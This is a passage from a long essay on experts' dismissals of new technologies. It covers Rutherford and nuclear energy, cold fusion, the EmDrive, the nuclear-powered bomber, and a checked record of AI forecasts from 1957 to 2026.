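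Nearly all the protons missed, because a nucleus is tiny, its positive charge repels protons, and a proton soon loses its energy to the electrons it passes. The New York Times' *ATOM TORN APART, YIELDING 60% MORE ENERGY THAN USED* (1932) gave the success rate as one in ten million. In 1936 Rutherford put it at one in a hundred million.

By 1933 Cockcroft and Walton could give each proton 700,000 electron volts. A hundred million protons at that energy carry 70 trillion electron volts, so the experimenters were spending about four million times the energy they got back. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives a much better rate for fast particles in general, about one direct hit in a million, but at that rate they would still have spent about 40,000 times the energy they got back. To break even, one proton in 24 would have had to split a nucleus, even without counting the power wasted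 in running the machine.

Ernest Lawrence, who was building particle accelerators in California, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship" and intended to keep trying. He was right that a faster proton is more likely to hit, but it also takes more energy to accelerate. Rutherford had good reason to doubt that better aim would ever make up a factor of millions.

### Other doubters, and two who disagreed

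Robert Millikan, the physicist who ran Caltech, had dismissed atomic energy earlier and for a different reason. In Science on 28 September 1928, he argued that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up. He said these made up less than 1% of all matter, and that most of the rest was already in a "state of maximum stability". In Scribner's Magazine in February 1930, he added that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork", so people could do no "titanic physical damage".

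Millikan was trying to calm fears as much as dampen hopes. The chemist Frederick Soddy had been warning since 1903 that the Earth was a store of explosives awaiting a detonator, and in 1927 the bishop of Ripon had suggested, half in jest, that physicists and chemists take ten years off. Millikan had good data on which elements could release energy, but Badash and colleagues point out that even 1% of the minable crust is a great deal of material. They also fault him for ignoring the energy released when light nuclei join, which the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington had proposed in 1920 as the source of the stars' heat. Millikan offered no evidence for his claim of foolproofing.

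Albert Einstein raised the same objection as Rutherford. On 29 December 1934, after he visited Pittsburgh, the Post-Gazette ran the headline "Atom Energy Hope is Spiked by Einstein". He compared bombarding atoms to shooting "birds in the dark in a country where there are not many birds". In January 1936 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said of using atomic energy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

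Some specialists disagreed. In 1935 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions in his Nobel lecture. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau gave a more useful answer when someone asked him in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, because he named the discovery that would make it possible. He accepted what Rutherford had said about protons and said that nuclear energy did seem to be science fiction with charged particles, but that if anyone found a reaction that neutrons started and that released more neutrons, "one is all set".

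### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin soon after the Reichstag fire, was living in London when Rutherford spoke. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled reading about the speech and thinking it over as he walked through the city. He stopped at a red light on Southampton Row, and as he crossed the road he saw that an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could keep a reaction going. In another draft of the story, *England 1933*, he mentions strolling through the streets but not the traffic light.

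James Chadwick had discovered the neutron at Cambridge in 1932. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. Rutherford's arithmetic assumed that an experimenter supplied the energy for every particle fired at a nucleus, including those that missed. In Szilard's scheme the reaction would produce its own neutrons, so the experimenter wouldn't have to supply that energy.

If every neutron splits a nucleus and releases two new neutrons, one neutron becomes two, then four, then eight. After ten steps there are 1,024, and after twenty about a million. By the eighty-first step, the reaction would have split nearly as many nuclei as a kilogram of uranium contains.

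In practice, neutrons often escape or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. The reaction therefore depends on how many of the neutrons released at each step cause another split, and a small change in that average can determine whether it dies out or explodes. If a thousand neutrons lead to 900 at the next step, and the ratio stays the same, about 350 are left after ten steps and 5 after fifty. If they lead to 1,100, there are about 2,600 after ten steps and 117,000 after fifty.

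A bigger lump of fissile material has less surface for its weight, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes and more are left to continue the chain reaction. This follows from the same law of squares and cubes that Newcomb had used to argue against the aeroplane. The smallest amount that can keep the reaction going is called the critical mass.

Szilard also proposed to Rutherford a chain reaction using charged particles, in which alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. This had the weakness Rutherford had described. If each stage worked once in a million tries, a million million alpha particles would produce only two. Rutherford was so annoyed that he complained to the first person he met in the corridor, and Szilard told a friend, "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office."

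Other British physicists were little more receptive to Szilard's idea of a neutron chain reaction. Szilard suspected that beryllium might work and asked Patrick Blackett, a physicist in London, about getting a large block of it. Blackett told him that he would have "no luck with such fantastic ideas in England". Beryllium turned out to be useless, and had looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. Szilard began applying for patents in March 1934 and assigned the one on chain reactions to the Admiralty to keep it secret.

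How much Szilard had invented is debatable. Nuclear Secrecy Blog questions whether the patented idea was an atomic bomb or even a reactor, since nobody yet knew that a nucleus could split in the way both require. Szilard knew what condition an element would have to meet but didn't know which element met it, though his first application listed uranium and thorium among elements that could in principle break up and release energy.

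Physicists had good reason to doubt Szilard's guess about beryllium, but less reason to ignore his suggestion to hire someone to test all 92 known elements, including uranium, one by one. He admitted that the work would be boring, but it would have been cheap compared with the value of what it might reveal.

### Was Rutherford hiding something?

The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford's public scepticism was partly a disguise. According to Backreaction, Jenkin thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might release nuclear energy. On this view, Rutherford's later denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the arrival of a dreadful weapon.

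Rutherford disliked the idea of such a weapon. In a public lecture in February 1916, he said he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people could live in peace. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this as a real intuition, though Badash and colleagues think it could have been idle chatter. Either way, Rutherford said it about two years before Chadwick discovered the neutron, so it can't show that he foresaw what neutrons might do.

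Rutherford's public statements about neutrons count against Jenkin's argument. At Leicester he described the reactions they caused, and Nature's report predicts that they will be "a very powerful weapon of research". *THE NEW CHEMISTRY*, a newspaper report from January 1935, records his explanation that slowing neutrons down could make some reactions a hundred times as efficient. In a January 1936 lecture, printed in Nature, he discussed the "new possibilities" that slow neutrons would open up if somebody could produce them in quantity with little energy. A man trying to hide the prospect of a bomb would hardly have pointed out this missing requirement in the leading scientific journal.

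Rutherford's private remarks don't suggest that he was secretly alarmed either. In 1922 he wrote to his old friend Arthur Smithells that there was no need to worry about atomic disintegration and that he slept "quite soundly at nights". That letter is too early to settle what he thought after 1932. His dealings with Szilard are better evidence, because Szilard wanted secrecy and would have been a natural ally if Rutherford had been hiding his alarm. Szilard later warned him that people might misuse chain reactions, but Badash and colleagues find no sign that he had persuaded Rutherford before Rutherford's death in 1937. Rutherford most likely meant what he said about protons, was less sure about neutrons, and hoped that nobody would make a weapon of either.

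### The discovery of fission

By December 1938 Szilard had given up. His last candidate, indium, had failed, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium nucleus is little more than half as heavy as a uranium nucleus, and until then physicists had seen nothing bigger than an alpha particle come off a nucleus.

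Lise Meitner, Hahn's former colleague, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the explanation over Christmas. A large nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid. An extra neutron can set it wobbling until it stretches and forms a narrow neck, and the electrical repulsion between the two ends then tears it apart. They calculated that each split would release about 200 million electron volts, more than ten times as much as splitting a lithium nucleus. Frisch called the process fission and confirmed it by experiment on 13 January 1939.

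When Frisch told Bohr about fission, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" In California, the theorist Robert Oppenheimer "proved" to a colleague that fission was impossible. A few hours later, he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope and accepted it. Within minutes he was suggesting that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

Physicists had been causing fission for years without noticing. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they had made new, heavier elements. In the January 1935 report, Rutherford lists four radioactive substances from such experiments, at least some of which were probably fragments of split uranium.

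Rutherford's calculation was sound for the processes he knew about, and no power station has ever run on protons fired at lithium. It could not cover fission, which nobody had yet recognised. Bickerton's case against the Moon rocket and Newcomb's against the aeroplane, by contrast, each left out something that scientists already understood, so a careful reader could have refuted them on the day they appeared. A reader in 1933 could at most have noticed how much Rutherford's remark depended on the words "with our present knowledge", when the neutron had been discovered only 19 months earlier. To turn the remark into a forecast, someone would also have had to estimate how long that knowledge would stay the same, which could not be worked out from his calculation.

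### From ten per cent to a bomb

Fission would be useful only if it released more neutrons, which could then split other nuclei. Frisch did not expect such a chain reaction, because uranium deposits had evidently not blown up. Rutherford had used the same argument in his 1922 letter, writing that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In fact, a uranium deposit at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, sustained a slow chain reaction about two billion years ago, when natural uranium was richer in the isotope that splits most easily. French scientists found the traces in 1972.

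Fermi, by then at Columbia University, was doubtful too. At the start of February 1939 Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that they should keep secret any work on neutrons from fission. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". Rabi pressed him, and he put it at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". The story comes from Szilard's memory many years later. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells it in arguing about the dangers of AI.

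Fermi's estimate of ten per cent looks low even given what he knew. A uranium nucleus that has just absorbed a neutron may hold 144 neutrons. If it splits into barium and krypton, the heaviest stable forms of these elements contain only 132 between them. Some of the spare neutrons will turn into protons, but it would be surprising if none were released. Szilard reasoned in much this way. Fermi was willing to test his estimate and set up an experiment. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium for a neutron source, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Teams in New York and Paris soon estimated that each fission released between 2 and 3.5 neutrons, close to the correct figure of about 2.5.

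Szilard thought he and Fermi really disagreed about what it meant to be cautious. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard wanted to assume the worst and prepare for it. They could have agreed that the chance was ten per cent and still argued about secrecy.

In February 1939 Bohr suggested that slow neutrons were splitting only uranium-235, an isotope that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Getting one kilogram of it would require processing at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium and separating atoms that are chemically identical and differ in weight by about 1%. On 16 April he told colleagues at Princeton that a bomb was out of the question because "it would take the entire efforts of a country". He accepted that the physics allowed one, and later that month he said publicly that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could wreck everything for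 miles around.

Bohr was roughly right about the effort a bomb would take: the American project cost two billion dollars and needed huge factories. But he underestimated what a government would spend, as did Woolley, who said in 1956 that nobody would pay to go to the Moon. In Britain, Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, also thought that nobody could make a bomb. Frederick Lindemann, who as Lord Cherwell would later doubt the V-2, had Churchill pass similar advice to the Air Ministry.

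In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated the critical mass of pure uranium-235. Earlier estimates had run to tons, but they found that a few kilograms would be enough, which meant processing perhaps a ton of natural uranium instead of hundreds. Their figure was too low; the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. But a factory could separate tens of kilograms, so a bomb was still feasible. According to Badash and colleagues, the calculation revived the British project and reinvigorated a faltering American one.

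Meanwhile, Fermi had been trying to produce a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, without separating the isotopes. He used blocks of very pure graphite to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, his team started a chain reaction, controlled it and shut it off. This was nine years after Rutherford's speech and less than four years after Fermi had put the chance of a chain reaction at one in ten.

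A reactor didn't prove that a bomb would work, because engineers still had to bring the bomb's material together before the first fissions blew it apart. In the spring of 1945 Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, still did not believe the bomb would work. Harry Truman wrote in his memoirs that Leahy had told him it would "never go off", and had said so "as an expert in explosives". Leahy gave this advice privately, whereas Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy in public. His expertise was in the chemical explosives used in naval shells, which work differently from a neutron chain reaction. On 16 July 1945 the first bomb, made with plutonium from reactors much larger than Fermi's, exploded in the New Mexico desert.

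## Dismissals that proved right: cold fusion, the EmDrive and the nuclear aircraft

In March 1990 David Lindley, an editor at Nature, praised Rutherford's confidence in dismissing atomic energy as "moonshine", although Rutherford had turned out to be wrong. Lindley wished that critics of cold fusion had been as confident, and wondered whether "unrestrained mockery" would have finished it off sooner. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that scientists rejected cold fusion too hastily, and find Lindley's example bizarre. The example was odd, but the critics have so far been right about cold fusion as a source of energy. Experts were also right to dismiss the EmDrive, a sealed microwave chamber whose inventor said it could push itself through space, and the American nuclear-powered bomber.

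### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had passed a current between platinum and palladium electrodes in heavy water, which contains deuterium (hydrogen with an extra neutron). They reported more heat than the current or any chemical reaction could supply, along with neutrons and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. They concluded that deuterium absorbed by the palladium was fusing inside the metal.

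The university's president suggested that Congress contribute $25 million to $40 million to a $100 million institute, according to a report published by the American Institute of Physics. The equipment was so simple that scientists around the world began trying to copy the experiment within hours. The US Department of Energy appointed a panel to investigate. The panel's report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), estimates that Americans spent several tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion experiments that year.

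Physicists doubted the claim because nuclei repel each other. Two deuterium nuclei have to come within about a hundred-thousandth of a nanometre to fuse. They are 0.074 nanometres apart in a molecule of deuterium gas and even further apart in palladium, at least 0.17 nanometres. Nuclei can occasionally tunnel through the barrier between them, but deuterium gas with the mass of the Sun would produce only about one fusion a year. The panel knew of nothing that could raise the rate by the 40 to 50 powers of ten that the reported results required.

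This argument alone might have failed as Rutherford's did, because palladium could have been affecting nuclei in a way nobody had thought of. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel prizewinner in physics, spent some of his last years looking for such a mechanism. But physicists also objected that the products of fusion were missing.

When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce helium-3 and a neutron about half the time, and tritium and a proton the other half. About once in ten million fusions, they produce ordinary helium and a gamma ray. One watt of heat from these reactions would come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to give someone standing a metre away a dose that would probably be fatal within hours of exposure. By their own figures, Fleischmann and Pons had detected about a billionth of the neutrons needed to account for the heat they reported.

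Supporters of the claim had to suppose that palladium both sped up fusion enormously and changed what it produced, and the panel found these two effects equally surprising. Some supporters suggested that the energy went straight into vibrations of the metal. That might explain the missing radiation, but fusion should still have produced helium or tritium, and nobody had found helium in the electrodes when the panel reported.

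The reported excess heat was doubtful too. Electrolysis splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, which escape from an open cell and take energy with them. A cell running at 5 volts and 1 ampere uses 5 watts. The gases should carry away 1.53 watts and leave 3.47 watts of heat. But if a quarter of the gas recombines inside the cell, it releases another 0.38 watts, which looks like excess heat worth about 8% of the input. Most of the reported excesses were between 5% and 30%. Most experimenters who used closed cells, where all the gas recombines and no such correction is needed, found no excess heat.

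The panel counted five groups that had reported excess heat in published or submitted papers and thirteen that had reported none. Fleischmann and Pons were among the five, and were the only ones to list no control experiments, such as a run with ordinary water. Panel members visited six laboratories but never saw a cell that anyone claimed was producing excess heat at the time. They read reports of sudden bursts of heat that they couldn't explain.

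Messinger and colleagues, two of whom work in the field, object that the negative experiments were not true replications. Fleischmann and Pons had not properly explained how they prepared the palladium, for example. They had also said that only 10% to 20% of their electrodes produced heat, while a well-known negative result from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came from a single electrode. This is a good objection to the MIT result, but other groups tested many more electrodes. Six of the thirteen gave the number of cells they had tested, about fifty in all. If one electrode in ten worked, the chance of fifty failures would be about 1 in 200. Some unknown detail of preparation could still explain the failures, but the groups that reported heat had used many kinds of palladium from different suppliers.

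Most physicists had made up their minds long before the panel finished. On 1 May, less than six weeks after the announcement, Steven Koonin of Caltech told a meeting of the American Physical Society that physicists were suffering from "the incompetence and perhaps the delusions" of the two chemists. The audience roared, according to The Scientist's *The Tempest In A Test Tube*.

The panel, which included Koonin, was more careful. Its July draft found no "convincing evidence" that cold fusion would be a useful source of energy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research* reported. The final report, in November, agreed, but its preamble admitted that nobody could yet prove or disprove every claim. Norman Ramsey, one of the panel's two chairmen, had threatened to resign unless the preamble was included. Even believers said that the effect came and went for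 unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any negative experiment as one of the times it hadn't worked. The panel opposed a special research programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments.

### Later tests of cold fusion

In late 2003 some scientists asked the Department of Energy to look at cold fusion again, which led to its *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004). A third of the eighteen reviewers were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were taking place. But only one thought the evidence was conclusive, according to Greco's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021), and none recommended a federal programme. Experimenters had found helium in 5 of 16 cases of excess heat, but so little that it could have been contamination. In the 1920s two German scientists had reported making helium from hydrogen in palladium, then realised that the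 helium had come from the air.

In 2015 Google began funding about 30 researchers, with a $10 million budget, to re-examine cold fusion. They published their results in Nature in 2019. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) reports that they tested 420 samples of nickel powder and found no excess heat. They also drove deuterium into palladium for weeks at a time and found no extra tritium. They had less success testing a long-standing claim that fusion begins once palladium holds 0.875 deuterium atoms per metal atom, passing that level only twice in several dozen attempts. They did not regard the case as closed.

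Researchers have since produced fusion in metals using particle beams. In 2025 a team led by Curtis Berlinguette, who had also worked on the Google project, fired deuterium ions at one side of a palladium foil while electrolysis loaded more deuterium from the other side. According to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025), the electrolysis raised the number of fusions by 15%. But the beam caused the fusion, and the extra deuterium gave it more nuclei to hit. The experiment produced about a billionth of a watt from an input of 15 watts, according to Nature Asia.

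*Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with much gentler collisions, down to 250 electron volts, which is still roughly ten thousand times the typical energy of an atom at room temperature. The fusion rate levelled off below about 2,000 electron volts, where it should have kept falling steeply. At the lowest energies it was more than a billion billion times the rate predicted for bare nuclei, but the predicted rate is so close to zero that the actual rate was still tiny. At the weakest settings, their figures imply about one detected proton every ten hours, in runs of 12 to 24 hours, so other groups need to repeat the experiment.

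When Karahadian and colleagues ran the electrolysis without the beam, a setup much closer to that of Fleischmann and Pons, they detected no fusion. They write that fusion in solids is not currently relevant to producing energy. It may have other uses, and Berkeley Lab (2026) is advertising a related method as a source of radiation that users can turn on and off.

Messinger and colleagues argue that the 1989 panel should have looked for convincing evidence that cold fusion was not real, because the world would lose so much by wrongly rejecting a source of cheap, clean energy. This is a good argument for funding some research, which the panel also favoured, but it isn't evidence that cold fusion works. Even ARPA-E, a US energy research agency that later put about $10 million into the field, said in 2021 that after more than 30 years nobody had a widely accepted experiment that worked on demand.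 Physicists reached their verdict on cold fusion as an energy source in six weeks, and it has held for 37 years. But those who treated the whole subject as unfit for study went too far, since the beam experiments show that metals affect fusion in ways that physicists still don't fully understand.

### The EmDrive

In 2001 the British engineer Roger Shawyer proposed an engine that would need no propellant. It was a closed metal cavity, shaped like a cone with its tip cut off, in which microwaves bounced around. Shawyer claimed the microwaves pushed harder on the wide end than the narrow end, which would move the whole cavity.

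The flaw in this is easier to see if the cavity contains compressed air instead of microwaves. The air does push harder on the wide end, which has a larger area. But it also pushes on the sloping side wall, and the part of that push directed towards the narrow end exactly makes up the difference. Otherwise any sealed bottle with a narrow neck would move off on its own. The forces from the microwaves cancel in the same way.

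Conservation of momentum makes Goddard's rocket work and rules out the EmDrive, though the New York Times thought in 1920 that the rocket broke the laws of motion. A reader with only school physics could have told the two engines apart by checking whether they expelled anything. A rocket's exhaust balances the momentum the rocket gains. Nothing leaves an EmDrive, so if it started to move through empty space, its momentum would have come from nowhere.

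Light carries a little momentum, so even a torch produces a very small thrust. The thrust of a beam is its power divided by the speed of light, or about 3.3 micronewtons per kilowatt. In 2016 Harold White's group at NASA's Eagleworks laboratory reported that an EmDrive had produced 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt, about 360 times as much, without emitting a beam.

A thrust that large would also break the law of conservation of energy. The energy a moving object gains each second is the force on it multiplied by its speed. At 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt, an EmDrive travelling faster than about 830 kilometres per second would gain more energy than it used, so it could power itself. An engine that emits a beam of light would have to travel faster than light to do the same, which is impossible.

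White's group used at most about 80 watts, so the force it reported was only about a tenth of a millinewton, roughly the weight of ten milligrams. Many things in a laboratory can produce a force that small. Three of the seven tests Shawyer summarised in 2015 had shown thrust in the wrong direction, and in one the experimenters could reverse the thrust by changing the springs in the apparatus. A Chinese group reported thrust in 2012 and found two years later that the thrust was an experimental error.

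Martin Tajmar's group at the Dresden University of Technology began testing EmDrives in 2015. By 2018 they had found that the apparent thrust hardly changed when they kept nearly all the microwave power out of the cavity. It came mainly from the Earth's magnetic field acting on the power cables. In 2021 they also explained White's result. They measured a similar thrust on a similar balance, but found that the engine was heating up and warping its fastenings, which shifted the balance's zero point. When they suspended the engine differently, the thrust disappeared. They concluded that their measurements refuted all EmDrive claims "by at least 3 orders of magnitude". Goddard's rocket had passed a similar check for false thrust in his vacuum tank.

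Physicists had correctly dismissed the EmDrive by 2006, when New Scientist put it on its cover and one of them wrote to the magazine that it was "as impossible as perpetual motion". Finding the cause of the false readings took another 15 years. Physicists didn't need that explanation to reject the engine, because it would have broken a law that had passed every test for more than three centuries. Testing every such idea would also have been impossible. NASA engineers who worked on exotic propulsion reported receiving about one unsolicited proposal every working day.

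### The nuclear-powered aircraft

Sceptics of the nuclear-powered aircraft could not argue that it broke a law of physics. The US Army Air Forces began the programme in 1946, hoping for a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. In 1948 the Lexington Project, a study group at MIT, judged that such an aircraft was probably feasible but would take about 15 years and more than $1 billion.

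A jet engine burns fuel to heat compressed air, which then expands and rushes out of the back. The designers planned to heat the air with a reactor instead, and this worked on the ground. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a small experimental reactor for the programme in 1954, and in 1956 General Electric ran a jet engine on heat from a reactor in Idaho. Between 1955 and 1957 a converted B-36 bomber, powered by its ordinary engines, made 47 flights with a one-megawatt reactor on board, only to test the shielding.

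The shielding was very heavy. About 5 centimetres of lead reduces a reactor's gamma rays to a tenth, so about 30 centimetres reduces them to a millionth. A shell of lead that thick around a core two metres across would weigh nearly 60 tons, and stopping the neutrons would take more material. Carrying this weight was conceivable, since a large bomber of the 1950s could carry more than 100 tons of fuel. But an ordinary bomber gets lighter as it burns its fuel, whereas a nuclear one would have to carry its shield for the whole flight and land with it.

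Designers could save weight by putting less shielding around the reactor and more around the crew. The crew of the converted B-36 sat in a cabin lined with lead and rubber that weighed more than ten tons. This arrangement let much more radiation escape in other directions, which made the aircraft dangerous to work on after a flight. In General Electric's design, the air passed straight through the reactor and could carry radioactive material out with the exhaust. A crash could also have scattered the reactor's core over the ground.

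Charles Wilson, the US defence secretary from 1953 to 1957, compared the nuclear aircraft to a "shitepoke", a large marsh bird that he said had little body or speed but could fly. He accepted that the aircraft was feasible but dismissed its worth. Supporters of the programme gained a new argument in December 1958, when Aviation Week falsely reported that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber.

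Meanwhile, the Air Force was finding other ways to reach distant targets. In January 1957 three B-52 bombers flew non-stop around the world in about 45 hours by refuelling in the air. The first American intercontinental missiles entered service in 1959. On 28 March 1961 President John F. Kennedy told Congress that he was ending the nuclear aircraft programme. He said it had taken nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, and that the possibility of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote".

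The programme had used about as much time and money as the Lexington Project had expected, but had not built the aircraft. Nobody showed that a nuclear aircraft couldn't fly, and one probably could have. The case against it was much stronger in 1961 than in 1946, mainly because long-range missiles, which Lord Cherwell had argued against in 1945, had removed most of the reason for a nuclear bomber.

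## Artificial intelligence: doubts and promises checked against results, 1957 to 2026

In November 1957, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted at a conference in Pittsburgh that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer had done either by 1967. The first forecast took almost forty years to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The second is harder to date because people disagree about which theorems are important. In 1996, a program written by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, without human help, but few people outside the field noticed.

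Both enthusiasts and sceptics of AI have made many well-known mistakes. The fairest way to judge them is to take claims about what would or would not happen by a given date and check what had happened by then. A single forecast that gives an event a 10% chance can't be judged this way, but a forecaster whose 10% forecasts keep coming true is underestimating the chances.

### Chess and the early disputes

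Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Machines couldn't do that by 1985, and they still can't do all of a plumber's or a nurse's work.

That December the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, issued *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He thought the field's early successes were misleading, and compared its claims of progress to those of a man who climbs a tree and reports that he is getting nearer the Moon. He wrote that one chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner and that none could "play even amateur chess". In 1967 Mac Hack, a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, beat Dreyfus. AI researchers were delighted, and liked to quote his sentence about amateur chess. Dreyfus replied that he had only been describing the programs of 1965, which was true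 of that sentence.

More fundamentally, he argued that a strong player senses which part of the board matters before calculating anything, and that a machine without this sense would be overwhelmed by the number of possible moves. Deep Blue managed without it by examining about 200 million positions a second.

In 1968 one sceptic, the Scottish chess master David Levy, bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The stakes grew to £1,250, and he won the bet in 1978 by beating the best program of the day. In 1989, 21 years after making the bet, he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor.

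In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, who concluded that no part of the field had yet produced "the major impact that was then promised". His conclusion fairly described the previous two decades, and the British government soon cut its support for most AI research. Lighthill's main technical reason was the "combinatorial explosion", the way possibilities multiply as a program looks further ahead. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, five for each side, means considering about 2.8 million billion sequences. Even Deep Blue would need about five months to do this.

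Programmers already knew how to avoid most of this work. Once a program finds a reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies. In the best case, this reduces the 2.8 million billion sequences to about 105 million, which Deep Blue could search in half a second. The number still grows exponentially, but the program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time. Lighthill was right that simple search would fail on most real problems, but his argument couldn't show how far a cleverer search would get. In a televised debate that year, he also called the general-purpose robot "a mirage". He gave no date, and nobody has yet built a robot that can do everything a person can, so his claim hasn't been disproved.

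### Go, X-rays and driverless cars

A few weeks after Kasparov's defeat, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who liked the board game Go, told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at it, "maybe even longer". Lighthill's argument is much stronger for Go, where a typical position allows about 250 moves. Even with the best possible pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would have taken nearly three hours to look ten moves ahead. Nobody knew how to write a good rule for judging who was ahead, either.

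AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, less than nineteen years later. Its neural networks had learned to pick out promising moves and estimate who was winning, first from millions of positions in human games and then from games AlphaGo played against itself. Dreyfus had been partly right, because a machine did need something like a player's sense of the board in Go, but he hadn't expected a machine to acquire one.

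Specialists were surprised too. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, told Wired that beating the top players might take ten years, though he added that he didn't like making predictions. A program did it 22 months later. Like Wilbur Wright in 1901, Coulom knew as much about the problem as almost anyone but had little basis for predicting when it would be solved.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, made the opposite mistake. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly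 and had meant only the analysis of images. That narrower forecast was much better, but it doesn't support his advice, because radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures.

Driverless cars were late as well. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin promised them within five years, according to Tech Policy Press' *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, counted them in about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities in 2025.

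In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks rightly agreed with a news report that was more pessimistic than most about when truly self-driving cars would reach existing roads. Prototypes had been fairly easy to build. Making a car reliable in all circumstances was much harder, and a car that drives well 99% of the time is useless as a taxi.

### Forecasts with numbers

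Any collection of famous remarks like Hinton's suffers from selection bias. Forecasting tournaments reduce this bias by fixing the questions in advance and scoring every answer.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for an AI forecasting contest with cash prizes for accuracy. One question concerned MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. A doctoral student in computer science who didn't much like mathematics had scored about 40% on it, and the best AI model 6.9%. The forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% in June 2022 and more than 50% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high.

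At the end of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%, about three years earlier than forecast. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, predicting 57% when the result was 67.5%. Their forecast for a test of video understanding was close. They were too optimistic on a fourth test, of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

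The large miss on MATH was partly due to the date. A week earlier the published record was 6.9%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic. Progress on a single test often comes in jumps, so a forecast for a single day can look good or bad by luck.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a larger exercise, held from June to October 2022. The institute, a non-profit, brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known.

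One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. On average, superforecasters had given the four outcomes a 9.7% chance and specialists 24.6%.

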